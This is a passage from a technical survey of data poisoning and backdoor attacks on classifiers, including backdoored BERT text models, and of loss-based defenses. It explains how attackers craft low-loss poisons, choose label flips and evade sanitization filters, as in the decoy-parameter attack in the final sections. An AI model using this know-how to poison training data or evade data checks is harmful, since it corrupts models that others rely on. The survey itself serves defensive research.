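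Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal output, which is 1 for the given label and 0 for the rest. The total is $2-2p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the given label. The losses for all $k$ possible labels add up to $2k-2$ whatever the model predicts, so the loss is symmetric. With ten classes and 40% noise, the formula gives $R^\eta=0.8+0.56R$. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum grows without limit as any of the probabilities approaches zero.

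Ghosh and colleagues randomized 60% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits. Mean absolute error still gave 98.0% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 58.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, mean absolute error gave 53.3% and cross-entropy 30.8%, though both gave 78.1% with correct labels. The theorem describes the best possible classifier given unlimited data, and real training may not find it. Ghosh and colleagues also noticed that cross-entropy was less sensitive to noise with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), however, describes dropout as ineffective against wrong labels.

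Mean absolute error trains slowly. Its gradient on the label's score has magnitude $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. At the start of training on 100 classes, $p$ is about 0.01 for every example, so the gradient is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. Correct labels that the model has yet to learn get the same weak gradient as wrong ones. On clean CIFAR-100 data, Zhang and Sabuncu got at most 38.3% accuracy from mean absolute error in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven. Results with mean absolute error can also be erratic. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026), its accuracy on a set of medical images fell to 48.8% with 10% of the labels randomized, then partly recovered at higher noise levels, while most other losses stayed stable.

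### Generalized and symmetric cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, generalized cross-entropy:

$$L_q=\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy. At $q=1$ it is $1-p$, half the mean absolute error. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_q=-p^{\,q-1}\,\nabla_\theta p=p^q\cdot\Big(-\frac1p\nabla_\theta p\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy gradient, so the new loss multiplies that gradient by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used, an example with $p=0.01$ keeps about 4% of its cross-entropy gradient, and one with $p=0.9$ keeps about 93%.

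Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, instead added a second term to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the label. The added term, reverse cross-entropy, swaps the two and measures how badly the label predicts the model's probabilities. This requires the logarithm of zero, which they replace with a negative constant $-C$. The reverse term then equals $C(1-p)$, which is mean absolute error again, up to scale. The full loss is

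$$L_{\text{sym}}=-\alpha\log p+\beta\,C(1-p)$$

Symmetric cross-entropy multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $\alpha+\beta Cp$, another factor that grows with $p$. Despite its name, it does not satisfy the symmetry condition, because it keeps ordinary cross-entropy to speed up training.

The table shows how strongly an example pushes up the score of its label under each loss, using the settings Wang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 ($\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=1$, $C=4$). Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because a different learning rate would rescale the whole row.

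| Loss | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Generalized, $q=0.7$ | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Symmetric | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Wang and colleagues compared three of the losses on CIFAR-10, with the following test accuracies.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Generalized | Symmetric |
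|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 89.3% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| 40% random errors | 78.7% | 82.4% | 85.3% |
| 60% random errors | 66.6% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| 40% errors between similar classes | 78.5% | 75.3% | 80.6% |

In the last row, only certain classes were mislabeled, always in the same way, with cats and dogs swapped and trucks labeled as cars. Generalized cross-entropy did worse there than ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu found the same in their own tests, 76.7% against 80.1%. They suggest that the network became confident in wrong labels because the classes were so similar, and a high $p$ restores an example's full influence. A truncated version, which trains on all examples at first and then ignores those with $p$ below 0.5, reached 82.3%. It is similar to trimming, but its cutoff is a fixed probability instead of a fixed share of the data.

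Gains are also smaller on real labeling errors. Symmetric cross-entropy raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.0% on a dataset of a million clothing photographs from online shops, about 38% of them mislabeled. The more recent *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to make a loss symmetric and tests the resulting losses on random, class-dependent and naturally occurring label errors.

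### From careless labels to poisons

Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on 500 of 50,000 training images and changes their labels. Early in training, the model might give these labels a probability of 0.01 and the labels of the clean images 0.9. With cross-entropy, the poisons would supply about 9% of the total gradient magnitude on the label scores, although they make up 1% of the data. With generalized cross-entropy, they would supply about 0.4%.

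But the poisons still have some effect at 0.4%, and all 500 images teach the model the same trigger. Each step that raises $p$ for one of them tends to raise it for the others, which increases their influence on later steps. Once the model has learned the trigger and $p$ reaches 0.9, each poison keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient, just as a clean image does. Random wrong labels don't reinforce one another in this way because they have no common pattern.

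A robust loss may never strongly down-weight a clean-label poison. If the model already gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a slightly altered dog, generalized cross-entropy shrinks that image's gradient by only 7%. It shrinks the gradients of unusual clean images with low $p$ far more, so the poison's share of the total gradient can rise. Gradient-matching attacks have a further advantage, because multiplying a gradient by $p^q$ changes its length but not its direction.

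The noise theorems do not rule out any of this. The basic theorem assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Ghosh and colleagues also prove a version in which the chance $\eta_x$ varies with the input, but it must stay below $(k-1)/k$ everywhere, and the wrong labels must still be equally likely. If the best classifier's loss on clean data is $\rho$, the one trained on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most

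$$\frac{\rho}{1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\eta_{\max}}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest chance of error at any input. With ten classes and $\eta_{\max}=0.8$, the bound is $9\rho$, and at 0.9 it becomes infinite. For an image that the attacker has chosen to mislabel, the chance of a wrong label is 1. A low poison rate over the whole data set does not help, because the condition applies to each input separately.

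A third theorem allows errors that depend on the class, if the correct label remains the most common one in each class and zero loss is possible on clean data. In a backdoor attack, the errors depend on the trigger and not just on the class. Most stop signs in the poisoned traffic-sign data keep their correct label, but every stop sign with a yellow square is labeled "speed limit". No clean example with a square contradicts this pattern, so a classifier that fits the data well under any of these losses should learn it. The theorems also assume unaltered inputs and limit only the average loss, so they don't cover clean-label poisons or an attack on a single image.

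### Label flips chosen by an attacker

An attack that changes only labels is the closest to the problem these losses were designed for. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BadLabel*, showed that it matters a great deal which labels the attacker changes. Their attacker trains a network on the clean data for 120 epochs and keeps a running score of how plausible each class is for each image. The attacker then picks the images with the least plausible alternative labels and gives them those labels. The relabeled images tend to be typical members of their original class, far from the boundary with other classes, and they form clusters. Clustered errors have fewer correctly labeled neighbors to outweigh them than randomly scattered errors do.

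The table shows each method's best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels were wrong. Peer loss and negative label smoothing change the loss function, while DivideMix separates examples by their losses.

| Training method | Random errors | Errors chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| Peer loss | 87.1% | 55.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 84.4% | 57.7% |
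| DivideMix | 95.1% | 58.4% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 86.7% |

Both modified losses beat cross-entropy on random errors but did slightly worse than it on errors chosen by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that networks learned the attacker's labels before the correct ones, the reverse of what happens with random errors. They did not test generalized or symmetric cross-entropy, but judging by their formulas, these losses would probably do no better. At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.1 for every label, right or wrong, so all examples have similar weight. After that, the losses give more weight to whichever labels the network learns first.

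Robust DivideMix, which Zhang and colleagues designed against this attack, uses a different signal to separate wrong labels from correct ones. After a few epochs the wrong labels have lower losses, but their losses are more sensitive to changes in the label. If the defender shifts every label slightly in the direction that raises its loss, the wrong labels end up with the higher losses. The defender then uses these shifted losses to pick a first set of mostly clean examples. The method still failed when 80% of the labels were wrong, with 27.4% accuracy. An attacker who controls even 40% of the labels is far stronger than most poisoning research assumes.

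### Backdoors that look like labeling errors

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed DBD, a three-stage defense meant to make backdoored images behave like ordinary labeling errors so that a noise-robust loss could expose them.

1. The defender trains most of the network without any labels, by teaching it to give similar features to differently distorted copies of the same image. The distortions damage the trigger, and a stop sign with a yellow square ends up near other stop signs.
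2. The defender freezes these layers and trains the rest on the given labels with symmetric cross-entropy. The label "speed limit" now conflicts with the image's features, so its loss is high. Symmetric cross-entropy separated poisoned from clean images more widely than cross-entropy did in a test with 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.
3. The defender keeps the labels of the images with the lowest losses, discards the other labels but not the images, and retrains the whole network on both groups.

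Huang and colleagues reported that this worked on several benchmarks. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) later got much less favorable results when they tested it in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which presents a rival method called HARVEY. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data, or half of the target class for the clean-label attack.

| Trigger | No defense | DBD | HARVEY |
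|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| Trojan patch | 100% | 99.99% | 0.9% |
| Picture blended over the image | 100% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Clean-label patch | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Trigger that varies by image | 100% | 83.2% | 0.8% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.9% | 15.3% | 1.2% |

Against the blended picture, 11.6% of the images that DBD had selected as trustworthy were poisoned, a higher share than in the original data. The results also varied with the network. On a smaller one, DBD limited the attack success rate to 7.8% for the blended picture and 14.2% for the Trojan patch, but average clean accuracy was only 69.3%, compared with 89.6% without a defense. The clean-label attack succeeded every time on both networks. Its images are correctly labeled, so even if the features ignore the trigger, the defender can't detect a mismatch between image and label.

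HARVEY also borrows from symmetric cross-entropy, but keeps only the reverse term and treats *low* loss as suspicious. In a normally trained network, most backdoored images have low losses. The defender therefore trains a second network on the low-loss images and makes it unlearn the others, until it recognizes little besides the trigger. The reverse loss lies between 0 and $C$, so the defender can split the data at $C/2$ ($p=0.5$) without knowing the poison rate. After a further step to recover misjudged clean images, the defender trains the final model on the remaining data with ordinary cross-entropy.

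The choice of loss affected accuracy more than security. When Zhao and Wressnegger split the data by symmetric cross-entropy instead, attacks still succeeded less than 1% of the time, but clean accuracy under the warping attack fell from 93.6% to 89.8%. With plain cross-entropy, it fell to 84.1%. HARVEY and DBD both use the noise-robust loss to sort the data, and the protection depends on what the defender does with the sorted data.

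### Maximum entropy loss for language classifiers

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Loss, the Silver Bullet Targeting Backdoor Attacks*, changed the loss to repair a model after an attack. Someone who downloads BERT, a pre-trained language model, may get a copy that an attacker has already trained on poisoned text. Cross-entropy taught that copy to be confident about the trigger. The repair trains it to be as unsure as possible, by maximizing the entropy of its output probabilities $q_c$ over $M$ classes:

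$$\max_\theta\;-\sum_{i}\sum_{c=1}^{M}q_c(x_i)\log q_c(x_i)$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. The defender first fits an output layer to the downloaded model using clean text, then trains the model with this objective until the average features of two classes almost coincide. By then the model can barely classify anything. Finally, the defender trains it on clean text with cross-entropy, which restores its accuracy but doesn't train it to respond to the trigger again.

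Liu and colleagues tested six backdoors in classifiers of movie reviews and news articles. On the reviews, ordinary training on clean text lowered the success rate of a rare-word trigger only from 99.9% to 94.5%. The maximum entropy stage lowered it to 19.5%, with 90.8% accuracy on clean reviews. Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary mistakes, since the classifier has only two classes and gets about 9% of clean reviews wrong. The average success rate across the six attacks fell by 53 percentage points on reviews and 82 on news with the maximum entropy stage, compared with 11 and 15 for ordinary training.

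Two attacks still succeeded on the reviews, at rates of 82.3% and 62.5%. Both directly change the numbers that represent the trigger words inside the model. Clean text seldom contains those words, so further training on it probably changes those numbers little. The defender also needs plenty of clean text. With a tenth as much, accuracy on the reviews fell to between 83.6% and 87.0%.

These experiments don't test whether the loss protects a model during training on poisoned data. The closest evidence comes from a test on accidental flaws in the data. Liu and colleagues added the entropy term to cross-entropy while training on sentence pairs with misleading patterns, such as words that happen to appear with one answer. Accuracy on thirteen test sets rose by 0.04 to 1.73 percentage points.

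## Do poisoned examples have high loss or low loss?

The defender suspects images with high losses in DBD but images with low losses in HARVEY. Two earlier defenses differ in the same way. Shen and Sanghavi found that networks fitted backdoored images later than clean ones, so they dropped the images with the highest losses. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that networks fitted backdoored images first, so they suspected the images with the lowest losses.

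A defender who makes the wrong assumption can do harm. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training images are backdoored and have losses near zero. Trimming the 2% of images with the highest losses then removes 1,000 clean images and raises the poison rate from 10% to 10.2%. If the backdoored images have high losses, a defender who follows Li and colleagues will isolate clean images and train the model to misclassify them.

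### Anti-backdoor learning

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average training loss. For all nine, the loss fell faster on backdoored images than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and for six, the loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two epochs. It generally fell faster for attacks with higher success rates. Backdoored images are easier to learn because a single trigger predicts the target class in all of them, while recognizing cats or trucks requires many different features. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes the attack weaker or requires more poisoned images.

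Even so, picking out the images with the lowest losses is not enough to find the backdoored ones, because after 20 epochs many clean images also have low losses. When Li and colleagues isolated images this way in a test with BadNets patches on 10% of CIFAR-10, only 26% of the isolated images were backdoored. Anti-backdoor learning therefore widens the gap between the losses of clean and backdoored images before it isolates the low-loss ones.

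1. For the first 20 epochs, the defender trains on all the data with a modified loss, where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ and $\gamma$ is a threshold:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i$$

If an example's loss falls below $\gamma$, the sign becomes negative and training raises the loss again. Li and colleagues used $\gamma=0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the given label. This keeps the losses of clean images from converging to zero, but the losses of backdoored images fall so fast that they drop below the threshold anyway.

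2. The defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest losses.
3. The defender trains on the full data set for another 60 epochs in the ordinary way to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, the defender minimizes the average loss on the other examples minus the average loss on the isolated ones. The minus sign makes this gradient ascent on the isolated examples, so the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

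With the threshold, all the isolated images in the BadNets test were backdoored. Unlearning works with a small sample because the backdoored images share a target class, so what the model unlearns on a few of them carries over to the rest. Deleting the isolated images and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%, because another 9% of the data was still poisoned.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%.

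| Trigger | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Trojan patch | 100% | 3.8% | 82.1% | 87.5% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 100% | 16.2% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| Trigger that varies by image | 100% | 18.5% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| Faint waves, clean-label | 99.5% | 0.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
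| Clean-label patch | 99.8% | 0% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| Average of ten attacks | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

The defense did worst against a composite attack, which builds its trigger from ordinary image features and still succeeded 29.8% of the time. The average success rate fell from 99.4% to 7.3% for five attacks on traffic signs, and from 99.6% to 6.0% for four attacks on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Applying the defense to unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns are harder to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns.

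The defense also worked at a poison rate of 1%, where none of six attacks succeeded more than 13.4% of the time. With half the data poisoned, four attacks succeeded between 5.0% and 27.3% of the time. With 70% poisoned, the image-dependent trigger succeeded 69.4% of the time.

### Why the two groups saw opposite patterns

The number of poisons may explain why the two groups' results differ. Shen and Sanghavi added 250 backdoored images, about 0.5% of the training set, while Li and colleagues used 5,000. Li and colleagues noted that Shen and Sanghavi had studied only simple BadNets attacks, but the type of attack can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also saw networks learn BadNets quickly. The learning rate doesn't explain the difference either, since both groups used 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

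*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, measured training losses on CIFAR-10 at various poison rates and trigger strengths. In most cases the loss fell faster on backdoored images than on clean ones, and more poisons or a stronger trigger made it fall faster. Differences in the gradients may explain this. When the trigger was a picture blended over the image, backdoored images had larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients agreed more with one another because they all pushed the model toward the same class. But when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, these gradients were too few to dominate the parameter updates.

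*BackdoorBench* also counted how often the model classified a training image correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. This happened less often to backdoored images than to clean ones when there were enough poisons and the trigger was strong enough, but more often with fewer poisons or a weaker trigger. The difference in loss between backdoored and clean images reverses under similar conditions.

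The reversal can be abrupt as the poisoning rate rises. When an attacker put a clean-label trigger on 5% of CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning isolated 500 images, all of them clean, and could not remove the backdoor. At 10%, all 500 isolated images were backdoored. The target class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so at the higher rate every training image in that class had the trigger, and the network could learn the class from the trigger alone.

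BadNets was an exception in these tests. Loss fell more slowly on its backdoored images than on clean ones, although the finished model had learned the backdoor well. *BackdoorBench* suggests that random shifts and crops during training damage a small patch and so delay learning it. Li and colleagues isolated suspicious images without using shifts or crops, which may be why they saw networks learn the same kind of patch early. Neither group compared otherwise identical runs with and without the shifts and crops.

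### Trigger strength and the number of poisons

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why strong triggers produce low losses. In its mathematical model, a stronger trigger moves the poisoned examples further into the target class's region, where they are easier to classify. Their gradients soon shrink nearly to zero, so the classifier stops learning about the trigger from them. For a fixed trigger strength at test time, the attack works best with a training trigger of intermediate strength. An attacker therefore has a reason to avoid the very strong triggers that are easiest to detect by their low loss.

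A backdoor attack can succeed with few poisons and a modest trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated the trigger strength $\alpha$ needed when the attacker poisons a fraction $\pi$ of one class. Success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$ in a model with fixed features, but on $\pi\alpha^4$ in one that learns its features from the data, as modern networks do. To use a hundredth as many poisons, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong if the features are fixed, but only $100^{1/4}\approx3.2$ times as strong if they are learned. The analysis covers a single artificial neuron, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 and other image sets, feature learning also reduced the trigger strength required at every poison rate.

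A backdoor can succeed even if the network learns it late. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time with only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. At the same poisoning rate, Shen and Sanghavi had seen networks learn backdoored images later than clean ones.

The number of poisons in each batch may matter too. In a handwritten-digit experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean data to a poisoned fine-tuning set could strengthen the poison's effect, but the effect weakened when so much was added that batches of 64 averaged less than half a poisoned digit. With batches of 256, Shen and Sanghavi's poison rate gives about 1.3 backdoored images per batch, compared with about 26 at a rate of 10%. However, the digit experiment measured how strong the effect was, not how early the network learned it.

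Availability poisons show a similar link between speed and damage. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and recorded when the training loss first fell below 0.5. The sooner this happened, the lower the network's peak accuracy on clean images. One error-maximizing poison reduced final accuracy to 8.2%, but accuracy had been 57.3% at epoch 8, so a defender with clean validation images could have stopped training then. With a simple pattern of four colored squares for each class, accuracy never exceeded 24.5%. Because these attacks poison every image, a defender can't use loss to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

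### Cover samples and low poison rates

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested anti-backdoor learning under less favorable conditions. One attack used a visible patch, another used a clean-label high-frequency pattern, and the third used a blended picture with cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Cover samples teach the network to ignore the trigger while the poisons teach it to predict the target class, so it learns the backdoor more slowly.

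The table shows the share of all poisons that the defender caught among the 5% of images with the lowest losses. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 0.3% poisoned | ImageNette, 5% poisoned | ImageNette, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 95% | 2% | 99% | 43% |
| Clean-label high-frequency pattern | 93% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Blended picture with cover samples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

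Choosing 5% of the images at random would catch about 5% of the poisons. In most of the failures the defense caught fewer, so the poisons must have tended to have higher losses than clean images, as Shen and Sanghavi observed. The attacks were still effective. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the patch succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model. The blended picture succeeded 82% of the time at the higher poison rate and 51% at the lower one.

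These results look much worse than those of Li and colleagues at a poison rate of 1%, but the rate may not be the only reason. Guo and colleagues also isolated images after 10 epochs instead of 20, with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

### Later defenses based on low loss

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes anti-backdoor learning and DBD as two ways of splitting the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool. Its own method, ASD, starts the clean pool with ten verified images per class and gradually adds low-loss images. ASD also briefly trains a second model on all the data to help distinguish poisons from difficult clean images. In tests by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ASD caught only 12% of the patch poisons at a 0.3% poisoning rate, even though it flagged half of the clean images.

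PIPD examines the network's internal activations to refine the set that anti-backdoor learning isolates. This reduces false alarms but can't help if the initial set contains no poisons, and PIPD caught none at the 0.3% poison rate. ESTI trains an additional model on verified clean images and uses two learning rates, 0.0001 to purify the clean set and 0.01 to purify the poisoned set. At the 0.3% poison rate, it caught every patch poison on CIFAR-10 but none on ImageNette. Against the attack with cover samples on CIFAR-10, it caught 30% of the poisons at the higher poison rate and 99% at the lower one, so a lower poison rate does not always make detection harder.

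Another approach lets part of the model learn the backdoor so that the rest does not. CBD trains one model for five epochs, which is meant to capture mainly the backdoor, then trains a second model to share as little information with the first as possible. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a separate branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. The branch absorbs it faster at higher poison rates, and the method still works when half the data is poisoned. When only 1% of the data is poisoned, however, clean accuracy is lower for some attacks because a weak backdoor is hard to separate from clean patterns that are also easy to learn.

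### Prototype-guided robust learning

Guo and colleagues propose PGRL, a defense that doesn't require the defender to know whether poisons have high or low losses. The defender needs ten verified clean images per class and trains on these alone for the first five epochs. PGRL then applies two checks to the full data set.

The first check compares each image's given label with one the defender infers from its features. For each class, the defender averages the verified images' features into a prototype, then assigns each training image to a similar prototype while keeping the classes roughly balanced. If the assigned class differs from the given label, the defender leaves the image out of that training step. This can expose a mislabeled poison if the network has not yet learned the trigger.

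The second check measures how far each image's features are from those of the verified images with the same label. The defender gives the image a weight $w_i$ between $-1$ and $1$, with lower weights for more distant images, and minimizes

$$\sum_{i\in T} w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of images that passed the label check. A negative weight makes the model unlearn an image. Once the model no longer predicts that image's given label, the defender sets the weight to zero. This check works if a strong trigger has moved the poisons away from clean images in the network's features.

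The table shows the share of poisons that each check caught on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and poison rate | Label check only | Distance check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, 5% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Visible patch, 0.3% | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Clean-label pattern, 0.3% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| Blended picture with cover samples, 5% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Blended picture with cover samples, 0.3% | 95% | 7% | 86% |

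The results only partly fit Guo and colleagues' explanation. If a low poison rate were enough to make the network learn clean images first, the label check should have caught the patch poisons at a 0.3% poison rate, but it caught only 5% of them. Cover samples seem to delay the backdoor much more reliably than a low poison rate does.

With both checks, clean accuracy was above 90% and the attacks' success rate was below 2% in every case on both data sets. Four further attacks, including one on speech recognition, succeeded at most 2% of the time. Training took 4.4 hours instead of 3.8. With just one verified image per class, the defense still limited the patch attack's success rate to 1%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. Without balancing the classes, accuracy was 16% and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The main tests assume an attacker who doesn't know the model or how the defender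 trains it.

### What a defender can do without knowing the attack

Pre-training can also change the order in which a model learns clean and poisoned examples. If its features already make clean examples easy to classify, the trigger is less useful as a shortcut. DBD relies on this when it trains features without labels, and pre-trained language models also tend to learn triggers late. The table lists the conditions that favor each pattern.

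| Condition | Poisons tend to have low loss early | Poisons tend to have high loss early |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | about 5–10% or more | well below 1% |
| Trigger | strong, and unaffected by random changes to the image | weak, or a small patch that crops and shifts can damage |
| Cover samples | none | present |
| Starting point | random parameters | features that already separate the classes |

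These tendencies have no precise cutoffs, and they can conflict, as when an attacker uses a strong trigger on very few images. The evidence also comes mostly from small images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that over 73% of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST digits.

A defender can't observe the poison rate or the trigger, and can't infer them from the loss distribution, because clean data also contain very easy and very difficult examples. Dropping the examples with the highest and lowest losses would remove useful data and still miss poisons with losses in between. Such poisons probably exist, since a gradual change from high to low loss would pass through the normal range. Some attackers exploit this ambiguity.

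A small set of verified examples is the most promising way around the problem, because the defender can use it to check labels and features without assuming which examples the model learns first. Checking ten images per class takes little work with ten classes, but more with thousands. Without verified examples, the defender can try to create a difference in loss between poisoned and clean examples, either by holding losses near a threshold (anti-backdoor learning) or by training the features without labels (DBD). Neither method was reliable against the clean-label pattern at a poison rate of 0.3%. On ImageNette, anti-backdoor learning caught none of those poisons, and DBD caught 11% but flagged about half of the clean images.

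## How do attackers defeat defenses that rely on the loss?

An attacker who expects the defender to drop or down-weight high-loss examples can make poisons with low losses. But these poisons hardly change the model, because it already fits them well.

### What a limit on the loss achieves

The cross-entropy loss of an example is $L=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives its label, so $p=e^{-L}$. Let $z$ be the scores that the network computes for the classes before turning them into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to these scores has the entry $p-1$ for the labeled class $y$ and $p_j$ for every other class $j$. The other probabilities add up to $1-p$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-p)^2$, and therefore

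$$\lVert\nabla_z L\rVert=\sqrt{(1-p)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2}\;\le\;\sqrt2\,(1-p)=\sqrt2\,\big(1-e^{-L}\big)$$

The gradient of an example's cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's class scores has a norm of at most $\sqrt2$, which it approaches when the model is certain of a single wrong class. The norm is at most 39% of that maximum when the loss is 0.5, and at most about 10% when the loss is 0.1.

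If a defense keeps only examples with losses below 0.1, an attacker needs at least 11 poisons to affect the model's update as much as one example with the maximum gradient. Using 500 poisons, or 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, has at most the effect of 48 of those maximum-gradient examples, and only if the poisons' gradients all point the same way. A poison whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction the attacker wants contributes only a fifth of its length. The attacker must therefore use more poisons or align their gradients better. When Hong and colleagues clipped gradients and added noise, a targeted attacker had to use more poisons. Gradient matching is one way to improve the alignment.

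The bound covers only the gradient with respect to the scores. In the last layer, the gradient for the weights is the score gradient multiplied by the example's features $\phi(x)$, so its length is $\lVert\nabla_z L\rVert\cdot\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and an attacker can offset a low loss with large features. A single point with a large input defeated trimming in the five-point regression example for a similar reason. A limit on the loss therefore works better when the defender also limits how far an example may lie from the rest of its class.

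Some loss functions offer even less protection. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^\top x)$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Its gradient is $-yx$ whenever the loss is above zero, so a poison with a loss of 0.01 contributes as large a gradient as one with a loss of 10 if their $x$ vectors have the same norm.

### Poisons built to pass a loss filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attacks support vector machines whose owner filters the training data. The attacker knows the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and adds poisons amounting to 3% of the clean data. The defender then removes 5% of each class using one of five filters. The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points with the highest losses, like the first round of trimming. Two distance filters remove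 points far from their class average, one measuring in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class averages. A fourth filter removes points with no close neighbors, and a fifth removes points outside the data's main directions of variation. An attack succeeds only if it raises the error whichever filter the defender uses.

An attacker can plan for the distance filters fairly easily, because poisons amounting to 3% of the data barely move the class averages. The attacker can therefore work out the permitted region in advance and search within it. The loss filter is harder to plan for, because a poison's loss depends on the trained model, which depends on the poisons. If the attacker required every poison to have a low loss under the current model at each step, the poisons could never move the model far.

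Koh and colleagues solved this by choosing the final model first.

1. The attacker trains a model on the clean data plus several copies of mislabeled test examples, preferably ones that the clean model already fits badly. The resulting "decoy" parameters, $\theta_d$, make many mistakes on the test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well.
2. The attacker searches for poisons that would make the defender's training end at $\theta_d$. Training ends where all the gradients cancel, so apart from a regularization term the poisons must satisfy

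$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_d}(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{poison}}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_d}(x_i),y_i\big)=0$$

3. During this search, the attacker allows only poisons that pass the distance filters and have a low loss under $\theta_d$.
4. The attacker repeats this for many sets of decoy parameters (48 for a spam filter) and keeps the poisons that cause the most test errors.

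If the attack works, the defender ends up with parameters close to $\theta_d$, where the poisons have low loss. A variant called the min-max attack repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss under the current model, choosing only among points with a loss of at most 0.25 under $\theta_d$. These points strongly affect the model at first, but their loss is low once its parameters are near $\theta_d$.

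The attacker also gains by placing many poisons at the same spot. Fitting one then fits them all, so the model lowers its total loss more by fitting them, and each poison has close neighbors. For support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that copies of two distinct points, one per class, can achieve anything a more varied set of poisons can, as long as the region each filter permits is convex. Adding a little random noise disguises the copies.

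The min-max attack raised the spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, and a movie-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, against whichever filter worked best. Without the decoy parameters, the loss filter held the spam classifier's error to 10%. The version of the attack that solves the equation above did almost as well, with errors of 22.5% and 27.8%, and took only 27 seconds to reach 17% error on the spam data.

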